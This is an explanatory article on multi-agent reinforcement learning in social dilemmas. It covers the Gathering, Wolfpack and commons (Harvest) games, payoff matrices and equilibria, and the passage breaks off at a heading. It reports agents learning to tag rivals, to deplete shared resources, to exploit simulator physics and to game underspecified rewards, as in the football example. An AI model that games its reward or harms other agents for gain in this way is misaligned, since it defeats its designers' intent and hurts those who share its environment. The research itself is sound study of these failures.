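# Exploitation and social dilemmas among agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning

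## Learning agents, individual rewards and social dilemmas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Often each agent learns from its own reward, and the group develops behaviour that no designer asked for. In published experiments, agents have attacked rivals, stripped shared resources until nothing grew back, left others to do work that would lower their own reward, and exploited errors in a simulator's physics. Researchers study such behaviour partly as a warning about AI systems that will operate side by side, and partly as a model of how people come to cooperate or fail to.

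Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, situations in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but greed or fear gives individuals a reason to defect. Game theorists had studied them for decades using small payoff tables. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to agents that must learn to move, gather and hunt before they can cooperate or defect.

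### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and is usually a neural network here. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate how much future reward each action will bring and usually choose the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally act at random to explore. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly.

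The agent maximises its expected return, a sum of rewards that usually gives less weight to later ones. This sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default. At that value, a 1-point apple counts for about 0.37 points if it is 100 steps ahead, and for less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps ahead. Discounting alone can therefore lead an agent to deplete a resource that would have yielded more if harvested slowly, even when no other agent is competing for it.

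A Markov game extends the setting to several agents. It consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Most games in this field add an observation function, because each agent sees only the area around it. Each agent still has its own expected return, but that return now depends on every agent's policy. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team, or sum to zero, as in chess. Social dilemmas belong to the large class in between, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls mixed-motive.

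The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to run a standard single-agent algorithm separately for each one. Each agent is then an independent learner, which learns only from its own observations and reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. An alternative is a single controller for the whole group, but Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this requires combining all the rewards into one number, which may be impossible when the agents' interests differ.

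Independent learning has a well-known problem called non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment changes as other agents learn. Suppose an agent can walk to an apple worth 1 point, and a second agent blocks the path in one episode out of ten. The walk is worth 0.9 points on average. If further training leads the second agent to block the path in six episodes out of ten, the walk is worth only 0.4 points, even though the first agent's policy and the rules of the game are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that non-stationarity removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms, which assume that the environment stays the same while the agent learns.

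The method nonetheless remains in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as simple and scalable, and as often surprisingly effective when the agents are alike, share network parameters and receive frequent rewards. Leibo and colleagues also chose it because they wanted to study the social effects of every agent using a given learning rule, and for that purpose they considered the shifting environment "a feature, not a bug". They acknowledged as a limitation that such agents do not reason about how the others learn. The behaviour that emerges therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule, and a different learner might behave differently in the same game.

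### The two-player dilemma

The classical dilemma has two players, each with two actions, cooperate and defect. Four letters describe the payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator the sucker's payoff S. Leibo and colleagues, following earlier work in social science, count the game as a social dilemma when all of these hold:

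- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an arrangement in which the players take turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4 meets the first two conditions. It also meets the third, since 2R = 6 is greater than T + S = 4. Both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) are present. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

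The other two standard games keep only one of the motives.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the partner cooperates, and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Stag Hunt, a player has reason to defect only when they expect the partner to defect. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore a lack of assurance that the partner will cooperate.

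### From single choices to policies

Cooperation is a single move in a payoff table, but in a Markov game an agent cooperates or defects over hundreds of steps. It may do so to a degree, sees only part of the world and can react to what the other agent has begun to do. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, where the returns from playing these policies against one another satisfy the four conditions above for at least some starting states.

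To check this, a researcher first picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent fires a beam that removes its rival from the game. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, and policies above a higher threshold count as defecting. The researcher then freezes the trained policies, plays cooperators against cooperators, defectors against defectors, and cooperators against defectors, and averages the returns for each pairing. These averages are the values of R, P, S and T in the empirical payoff matrix. In the 2017 paper, the apple-gathering and hunting games both produced a prisoner's dilemma, although changing the rules affects the two games quite differently.

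The definition leaves much to the researcher's judgment, since policies between the two thresholds belong to neither set and another measure of behaviour could classify the same agents differently. It has nonetheless remained in use. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still describes sequential social dilemmas as matrix games extended in space and time, in which selfish actions bring immediate rewards and the harm to the group builds up later.

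### More than two players

A payoff table for five players needs five dimensions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a Schelling diagram, which plots one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate.

In a made-up game, four players live beside a polluted river, and everyone starts with 1 point. Each player who cleans the river adds 2 points to the return of all four, including its own, but loses 3 points for the effort.

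| Other players who clean | Return from cleaning | Return from not cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

Each player earns 6 points if all four clean and 1 if nobody does. Yet on every row, a player earns one point more by staying away from the river than by cleaning, so greed and fear are both present. The table also shows what Du and colleagues call the minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would if everybody defected. Here it is two, since a pair of cleaners earns 2 points each, compared with 1 if nobody cleans.

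Hughes and colleagues require that players do better under universal cooperation than under universal defection or as an exploited cooperator, and that fear, greed or both be present. Their formulas for fear and greed compare a defector with a cooperator in the same group. The diagram compares one player's two options, and only this comparison shows whether anyone has a reason to defect. If players lost 1 point by cleaning the river instead of 3, a player who stayed away would still earn more than the cleaners around it, but every player would gain by cleaning, so there would be no dilemma.

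The river is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals give up something to provide a resource that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists, and each individual gains by taking more of it than the group can sustain. In both cases, researchers have to force some agents into a role before they can draw the diagram for a simulated world. Hughes and colleagues, for example, made some agents free-ride by disabling their cleaning action. Such a diagram shows that the incentives of a dilemma exist among the policies compared, but not which of those policies unconstrained agents will learn.

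### Faulty rewards and conflicting interests

Bad outcomes in these games have two causes, which are often conflated. One is an underspecified reward, which omits something the designer cares about, so that unwanted behaviour scores at least as well as wanted behaviour. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This failure can occur with a single agent, and a better reward would fix it.

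The other cause is conflict of interest. Suppose four owners each send an agent to the river and want it to earn as much as possible. Each agent maximises exactly the reward its owner intended, yet each owner gets 1 point when 6 were available. No owner can fix this by changing their own agent's reward, because an agent that cleans alone gets nothing. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. They also distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together.

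The distinction between the two causes depends on who designs the agents. If a single laboratory trains all four agents and wants a clean river but rewards only individual points, its reward is also underspecified, because it omits the group's welfare. Most experiments in this field have one designer, so their results apply to conflict between independent owners only if the individual rewards are treated as given.

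"Exploitation" also needs care, because agents can exploit different things. An agent may exploit another agent by removing it as a rival or living off its work. It may exploit a shared resource by harvesting faster than the resource recovers. It may also exploit the simulator, as when agents in a game of hide-and-seek used flaws in the physics to make moves the designers had not foreseen. The first two can occur even in a flawless simulator. Reinforcement learning also uses the word in a neutral technical sense, for choosing the action that currently looks best instead of exploring others.

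Researchers often try to change the outcome by adding to the agents' rewards instead of changing the environment. The extrinsic reward is what the environment gives, such as one point per apple. Intrinsic motivation is an extra reward computed inside the agent, which learns from the sum of the two. The extra reward may depend on novelty or on how others fare. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma above adds half of the other's payoff to its own, R becomes 4.5, P 1.5, S 2 and T 4. This removes both greed and fear, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Any weight above one third on the other's payoff has this effect, while a weight of one quarter leaves the dilemma in place. Because the extrinsic payoffs stay the same, experiments usually judge success by the collective return, the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards.

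### Equilibrium, and behaviour that has merely settled

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. The outcome need not be good. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, and in the river game, the only equilibrium is that nobody cleans. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

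Which of the two outcomes a pair of learners reaches can depend on features of the game other than its payoffs. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of independent learners in a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Each agent gained 25 points when the two caught the stag together and 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. The payoffs stayed the same across eight versions of the game, which differed in whether the agents and the stag started at random places and whether the stag moved at random. In five versions, the agents' rewards were high enough to show that they hunted together at least part of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled for plants, for a combined return of about 4 instead of the 50 they would have gained by hunting together.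 The study is small, with five training runs per version, but it separates the effect of the incentives from the difficulty of learning to act on them.

Behaviour that has stopped changing in training is not necessarily an equilibrium. Murphy reports that in games with two players and two actions, gradient learning with very small steps does not always converge, but when it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to richer games. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) constructs games in which gradient learners are drawn to resting points that are not Nash equilibria, which it calls "artifacts of the players' algorithms". By contrast, Mazumdar (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found that in a standard class of control problems the only resting points are equilibria, but learners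 can fail to reach them and circle indefinitely.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves a more favourable result: in the Markov games it studies, the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent's gradient offers further improvement. A flat reward curve is not enough to show that this condition holds, because neural networks can plateau for a long time during training, and an agent that has stopped exploring may never try the policy that would give it a higher reward.

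Researchers can test directly whether trained policies are in equilibrium. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses such a test for two-player zero-sum games, freezing one agent's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, and training a new agent to do as well as it can against that policy. The same test works in social dilemmas if the researcher freezes all agents but one and compares the new agent's return with that of the agent it replaced. A higher return proves that the original policies were not in equilibrium. If the new agent does no better, equilibrium is more likely but not proven, because the new agent may also have missed a better policy.

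## Gathering and Wolfpack: when agents learn to attack or to hunt together

Leibo and colleagues defined sequential social dilemmas and built two games to study them. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. The 2017 experiments varied first the games and then the agents to find out when independent learners fight and when they work together.

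### The rules of the two games

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid in episodes of 1,000 steps. On each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. It sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side.

In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of steps after it is collected. Two hits from the beam remove the rival from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points and takes none from the victim, so its only use is to leave the attacker alone with the apples for a while. Because the apples return on a timer, the agents cannot exhaust the supply, unlike in games about overharvesting. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name "Gathering" for an overharvesting game, in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby.

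In Wolfpack, when either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. Each wolf receives more for a joint capture than it would for capturing the prey alone. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by imagining scavengers, which may steal the carcass from one wolf but less easily from two.

### How the agents learn

Each agent uses Q-learning, with its own neural network, called a deep Q-network, to estimate the value of the eight actions. The default network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. After each step, the agent stores what happened, and training draws on these stored steps to correct the estimates:

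Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here o is what the agent saw, a is the action it took, r is the reward, o′ is what it saw next, and α sets the size of the correction. The maximum is the estimate for the best next action. Suppose the network's estimate is 0.5 for stepping onto an apple and 0.6 for the best action after that, and the apple gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.594 = 1.594. If α is 0.1, the estimate for stepping onto the apple rises from 0.5 to about 0.61.

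This formula also explains how an agent can learn to attack even though attacking itself earns no reward. The network first has to learn that the agent collects more apples when the rival is absent. That higher value then feeds back to the second hit, which removes the rival, then to the first hit, and then to the turn that brought the rival into the line of fire. Collecting apples is much easier to learn because the reward is immediate.

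The agents act at random on every step when training begins, and on one step in ten by the end. Since one of the eight actions is firing the beam, even an agent that has learned no aggression fires it by chance about 12 times per episode at that final rate. Training in Gathering lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

### Scarce apples and shared prey

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by counting how often an agent fired its beam and dividing by the time both agents were in the game. Without the division, an agent that kept its rival out of play would look peaceful, because it would have nobody to shoot at.

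Leibo and colleagues then varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out. The agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. The researchers call the removal time the "conflict cost", but a longer removal hurts only the victim and benefits the attacker. The differences between environments emerged early in training and mostly persisted. Where further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

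In Wolfpack, the measure was the average number of wolves within the capture radius when the prey was caught. It rose with the group bonus and with the radius. Wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other. The effect of the radius is harder to interpret than that of the bonus, because two wolves that ignore each other will more often both be inside a large radius. Part of the increase may therefore not reflect any change in their behaviour.

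### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Changes in behaviour do not show whether the agents face a dilemma. For that, Leibo and colleagues estimated the empirical payoff matrix in four steps:

1. Train agents under contrasting conditions. In Gathering, one set of agents learned with plentiful apples and short removals, and another with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the contrast was between a high and a low group bonus and capture radius.
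2. Label the resulting policies. Policies from the plentiful apple world, which seldom fire, count as cooperative, and those from the scarce one count as defecting. Wolves trained with a high bonus and radius count as cooperative.
3. Choose the version of the game to analyse, for example one particular apple return time and removal time.
4. Sample a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, play out the four pairings, and repeat with new samples until the average returns settle.

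The procedure yields one matrix for each version of the game. Some versions of Gathering were not dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation did not beat mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the rest were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three standard types: prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The paper's headline statement that both games are prisoner's dilemmas is therefore true only of some versions.

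Greed in Gathering is easy to understand, since an agent that removes its rival gets all the apples. The fear condition, P > S, is less obvious because fighting takes time away from collecting. Leibo and colleagues explain that two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no time alone with them.

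Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent collects 8 apples per 100 steps when alone and 5 when its rival is present. Two peaceful agents each collect 50 apples in a 1,000-step episode. If both fight, each might be out of the game for 400 steps, alone for 400 and busy aiming for 200, which gives each of them 32 apples. If only one fights, the peaceful agent might be out for 800 steps and collect 10 apples in the other 200, while the attacker collects 64. The payoffs are then T = 64, R = 50, P = 32 and S = 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The order of the payoffs depends on the tagging rules. If two fighters could pin each other down so that neither reached an apple, P would fall to 0 and the game would become Chicken.

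Yasir and colleagues applied the same procedure to three versions of their grid Stag Hunt in which agents almost always settled for plants. To obtain cooperative policies, they first trained agents in a world where plants gave no reward and each step carried a 0.5-point penalty, then moved them to the normal game. In one version, a player's average returns over 5,000 episodes were as follows:

| | Partner trained to hunt | Partner trained to forage |
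|---|---|---|
| Player trained to hunt | 15.29 (R) | 0.49 (S) |
| Player trained to forage | 2.02 (T) | 1.98 (P) |

The matrix has fear, since 1.98 is more than 0.49, but no greed, so it is a Stag Hunt, like the game the grid world was based on.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, still describe the same route from sequential games to payoff matrices.

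### Patience, stored experience and network size

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied the learning agents, and those that discounted the future less defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of an attack comes only later. Suppose an agent loses 1 apple now by attacking and gains 2 extra apples 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 2 apples are worth about 1.21 apples now, so the attack is worthwhile, but with a factor of 0.97 they are worth only about 0.44, so it is not. Patience therefore favors attacking in Gathering, although it can help preserve a resource that runs down. When apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain.

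Leibo and colleagues found that agents defected less in both games when they stored 1 million steps of experience (about 1,000 episodes) rather than 100,000 (about 100 episodes). They suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of the other agent helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and that in Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

Of the three changes, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but reduced lone captures in Wolfpack. Agents with the larger network were more aggressive however scarce the apples were, according to *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary that Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote for the website of their employer, Google's DeepMind laboratory.

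Their explanation is that defection is harder to learn in Gathering, while cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a peaceful apple collector can almost ignore the other agent, but an attacker has to track a moving rival, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to follow only the prey, while a cooperative wolf must also take account of its partner. The larger network made the harder behaviour more common in each game.

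The account fits both results, but the experiment does not test it directly, because Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes without separately measuring how hard each behaviour was to learn. One could measure this by keeping the other agent's policy fixed and recording how much training a small and a large network each need to learn to tag that agent or to hunt with it.

### What the payoff matrix leaves out

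The opposite effects of network size are the paper's main argument against modelling such situations with payoff matrices alone. When Gathering and Wolfpack both yield a prisoner's dilemma, a matrix model treats them as the same game and cannot explain why a larger network favours defection in Gathering but cooperation in Wolfpack. Changing the four payoffs would not help, because they describe what happens once both players have mastered their policies. A learning agent starts out unable to cooperate or defect effectively, and may settle on whichever is easier to learn before it discovers what the other would earn.

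With the payoffs in Yasir and colleagues' matrix, hunting is the better choice if there is more than about a 10% chance that the partner will hunt too. Yet the agents trained from scratch foraged. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, meaning the safer choice when a player is unsure what the partner will do. But by the usual definition, hunting is risk-dominant here, because a player loses 13.27 points by foraging when the partner hunts and only 1.49 by hunting when the partner forages. The payoffs therefore do not explain why the agents foraged. The difficulty of catching a randomly moving stag together is a better candidate, especially since agents that had first practised hunting continued to hunt at least some of the time.

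Changes that leave the type of dilemma the same can also affect what agents learn. Altmann and colleagues tested a method in which agents learn to reward one another for helpful behaviour. It produced high cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma but failed under different payoffs that preserved both greed and fear. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the amount of random exploration can affect cooperation among agents that share one Q-network.

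Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017) replied to the 2017 results that "of course it all depends on the game" and called the difference between the two games fairly obvious. But predicting how a particular game will turn out is harder than agreeing that the game matters. The post itself reverses the results, saying that more complex strategies lead to cooperation in Gathering and to less of it in Wolfpack.

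### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

Press coverage drew a simpler lesson from the work, that smarter agents are more aggressive. Business Standard's *Google just found the question it can't answer* described the result in Gathering as chilling and called the agents with larger networks "more intelligent". The article also covered Wolfpack, where larger networks made agents more cooperative, which refutes the general claim.

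"Smarter" also overstates what Leibo and colleagues changed. They varied the number of hidden units in a small network, which they say "may be interpreted as" cognitive capacity. They also caution that their agents model only the part of cooperation that arises from habit, not conscious deliberation. Their website summary, however, compares the trained agents to the perfectly rational actors of economic theory. The paper's description is safer, because an agent that attacks more when its network is larger has become better at learning a skill but has not necessarily reasoned its way to a selfish strategy.

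Recent work on large language models, AI systems trained mainly on text, gives the slogan mixed support. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with reasoning abilities cooperated less in public goods games. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation.

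*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models on a group task in which agents lost nothing by helping others, so the task was not a social dilemma. General ability barely correlated with the group's performance (r = 0.16). OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, and the more capable o3 only 17%. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

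In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write the program that controlled ten agents in Gathering. The best programs, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned the group an average of 4.59 points per step, compared with 1.29 for a simple program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired. Peaceful behaviour may be easy to learn in Gathering, but sharing the apples efficiently takes coordination, as Leibo and colleagues had suggested it might.

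When Gallego gave the language models measures such as equality alongside the average reward, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. Given only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines, although Gemini's programs scored almost the same either way. All ten agents ran the same program, and the language model's task was to raise their average reward. An attack that only moved apples from one agent to another would not have raised that average, so the experiment does not show what more capable agents would do if each had its own interests.

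### Who decides what counts as cooperation

The experimenters choose the cut-offs between cooperation and defection, so a critic could suspect that the dilemma depends on that choice. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues selected policies by the environment in which the agents had trained, which makes it harder to adjust the cut-offs until a dilemma appears. But an agent from the plentiful world may have had little practice at dodging beams, so its low return against an attacker in a scarce world may partly reflect inexperience and not just its peacefulness.

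Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, offer a partial answer to the objection about cut-offs. In Gathering, they trained defecting policies on each agent's own reward, and cooperative policies on that reward plus half of the other agent's. They then blended the two in steps of one tenth, so a policy with a cooperation degree of 0.3 gives 30% weight to the cooperative policy's action probabilities and 70% to the defecting policy's. They played policies with different degrees against each other in Gathering and in a second fruit-collecting game. As both agents became more cooperative, their combined reward rose. When one agent's degree stayed fixed, the other earned more by becoming less cooperative. The conflict between individual and group reward therefore exists along the whole scale, and does not depend on where a researcher sets the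 cut-off.

The researchers still choose the two ends of the scale, and some policies do not fit on it. An agent that fires only after a rival has fired at it will look peaceful beside a peaceful partner and aggressive beside an attacker, so its beam rate depends on the partner as much as on the agent. Newer definitions still need labels. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts from policies labelled as cooperative or defecting, and uses learning algorithms to find them.

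*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids the labels by using the price of anarchy, which is the highest total return the players could achieve divided by their total return in equilibrium. A ratio above 1 indicates a dilemma. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the players can earn 6 points between them but get 2 in equilibrium, so the ratio is 3.

This removes one judgment but makes the test harder to carry out, because researchers must know the game's equilibria, which are often impractical to compute in games like Gathering. The usual version of the ratio, which takes the worst equilibrium, also covers cases without any conflict of interest, such as two teammates with identical rewards who are stuck in a poor equilibrium because neither can improve matters alone. The labels chosen by Leibo and colleagues are open to dispute, but they allow researchers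 to check for greed and fear separately.

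## The commons game: overharvesting, exclusion and territory

In Gathering, apples come back on a timer no matter how many the agents have taken. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave independent learners a supply they could destroy. As twelve agents became better at harvesting, they took every apple on the map and collected fewer overall than they had when acting at random. Their harvest later recovered, mainly because they had learned to remove one another from play.

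Fisheries, groundwater basins and shared pastures are examples of what economists call common-pool resources. Keeping people from using them is hard, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, such as the new fish that the stock produces each year. Taking more than the flow shrinks the stock, and a smaller stock produces a smaller flow. Standard economic models predict that self-interested users will deplete the stock, which is called the tragedy of the commons, although real communities sometimes avoid it. The commons game, which later papers call Harvest, simulates this problem on a grid.

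### How the apples grow back

An agent earns 1 point for each apple. On every step, an apple may regrow on an empty spot, with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

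Ten empty spots with five apples near each of them together produce about one new apple per step. If the agents leave only one or two apples near each spot, the ten spots produce one apple every ten steps. Overharvesting therefore slows regrowth, so continued harvesting at the same rate depletes the patch faster. Once the last apple in a patch is gone, nothing grows there until the next episode resets the map.

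The agents learn in the same way as those in Gathering and can also fire a beam. Here a single hit removes the victim from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, the hit itself changes nobody's score, but the attacker spends time chasing and aiming.

The game resembles laboratory experiments in which human participants could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues consider removal more realistic than a fine because it affects what happens in the game, not just the scores. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, saw no reason to call either more realistic and thought they modelled different incentives. Hughes and colleagues later used a version of Harvest with fines instead of removal.

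### Four ways to measure a group

With a single learner, a rising return shows that learning is going well. When several agents have conflicting interests, one agent's return reveals little about the group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. In a 100-step episode, agents that eat steadily throughout would score about 50, and agents that eat everything in the first 20 steps would score about 10.
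- Peace is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, a score of 12 means that nobody was hit.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, equality is

E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × sum of all returns)

Suppose four agents collect 25, 5, 5 and 5 apples. The first agent's return differs from each of the others by 20, and counting each pair in both directions gives a sum of 120. The divisor is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so the Gini coefficient is 0.375 and equality is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If each agent had collected 10 apples, equality would be 1. If one had taken all 40, it would be 0.25, the lowest possible value for four agents. Equality doesn't depend on the size of the harvest. It is 1 whether the four agents collect 1 apple each or 10 each, so it can be high even when the commons is ruined.

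The name "peace" is somewhat misleading because the measure tracks how many agents are free to harvest, not how aggressive they are. For example, firing a beam that misses does not lower the score.

### A lone agent and a crowd

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map where even a randomly moving agent sometimes eats every apple. The trained agent came close to the best possible route, which takes apples without exhausting the patches. Discounting future rewards can lead even a lone agent to overharvest, but the discount factor of 0.99 was not low enough to make this agent exhaust the supply.

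In a group, the agent that picks an apple keeps it, but everyone shares the loss of future growth. Suppose that picking an apple from a thin patch reduces future growth by 3 apples. A lone agent bears the whole loss, so it does better to wait. If twelve agents share the patch equally, the one that picks gains 1 apple and loses a quarter of an apple, its twelfth of the lost growth. It also cannot save the patch by holding back, because the other eleven have the same reason to pick.

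*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a guide to a collection of test games for multi-agent learning, notes that a lone agent has no reason to take the last apple in a patch except near the end of the episode. An agent in a group does have a reason, because another agent may take the apple first. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* reports that, in that collection's version of Harvest, groups of two to four learners kept up a good harvest in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples.

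### Inexperience, depletion and recovery

Perolat and colleagues moved the group to a larger open map. They designed it so that one agent could not empty it alone, but several harvesting together easily could. Training went through three phases.

The first phase, called naïvety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they came across. This was slow enough for the apples to regrow, and the group's efficiency was already near its peak. The agents then learned to head for dense patches and not to fire, since firing brought no benefit while apples were plentiful, and peace rose.

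In the second phase, tragedy, the agents had learned to harvest apples so quickly that the stock had no time to recover. At the height of this phase, they had picked all the apples by about step 500, well before the end of the episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random.

Each agent became better at what its reward encouraged, yet each ended up worse off. A fast harvester does better than a slow one whatever the others are doing, so all the agents learned to harvest faster. This is a particularly damaging form of the non-stationarity of independent learning, because as the other eleven agents improved, they destroyed the supply that each agent's skill depended on.

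Recovery, or maturity, began at about episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival left them an apple the rival would otherwise have taken. Scarcity made attacks worthwhile in Gathering for the same reason. With further training, the agents also fired when apples were more abundant, and peace steadily declined. Meanwhile, efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, and apples lasted the whole episode.

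Those original levels came from random movement, so after thousands of episodes the group was collecting only slightly more than twelve untrained agents would, although each agent was far more capable.

### Why the harvest rose as peace fell

Every hit takes an agent off the map for 25 steps. If agents spend an average of 75 steps in play before being hit again, each is absent a quarter of the time, and a group of twelve has nine agents harvesting on average. With fewer agents harvesting, patches stay denser, and dense patches regrow up to ten times as fast as sparse ones. The nine can then collect more apples in total than twelve could from a depleted map. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so the removals that ease pressure on the apple supply also lower peace.

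Perolat and colleagues repeated the training without the beam to check that it mattered. The agents' final sustainability was considerably lower, and they often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. This supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of thinning the group, because a beam can also keep rivals away from a particular patch or teach them to avoid places where they are likely to be hit. One could separate these effects by training without the beam and removing agents at random, as often as the mature agents removed one another. If the apples lasted just as well, thinning alone would explain the recovery.

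It is also unclear how consistently the three phases occur. A reviewer for NIPS asked how many training runs were averaged to produce the curves, and the published caption gives no number. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the collapse and recovery with deep Q-networks, but in a single run. When they trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the collapse occurred without a recovery, even with prolonged training. The game's incentives therefore do not guarantee a recovery, even when agents have the beam.

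### Holding a territory

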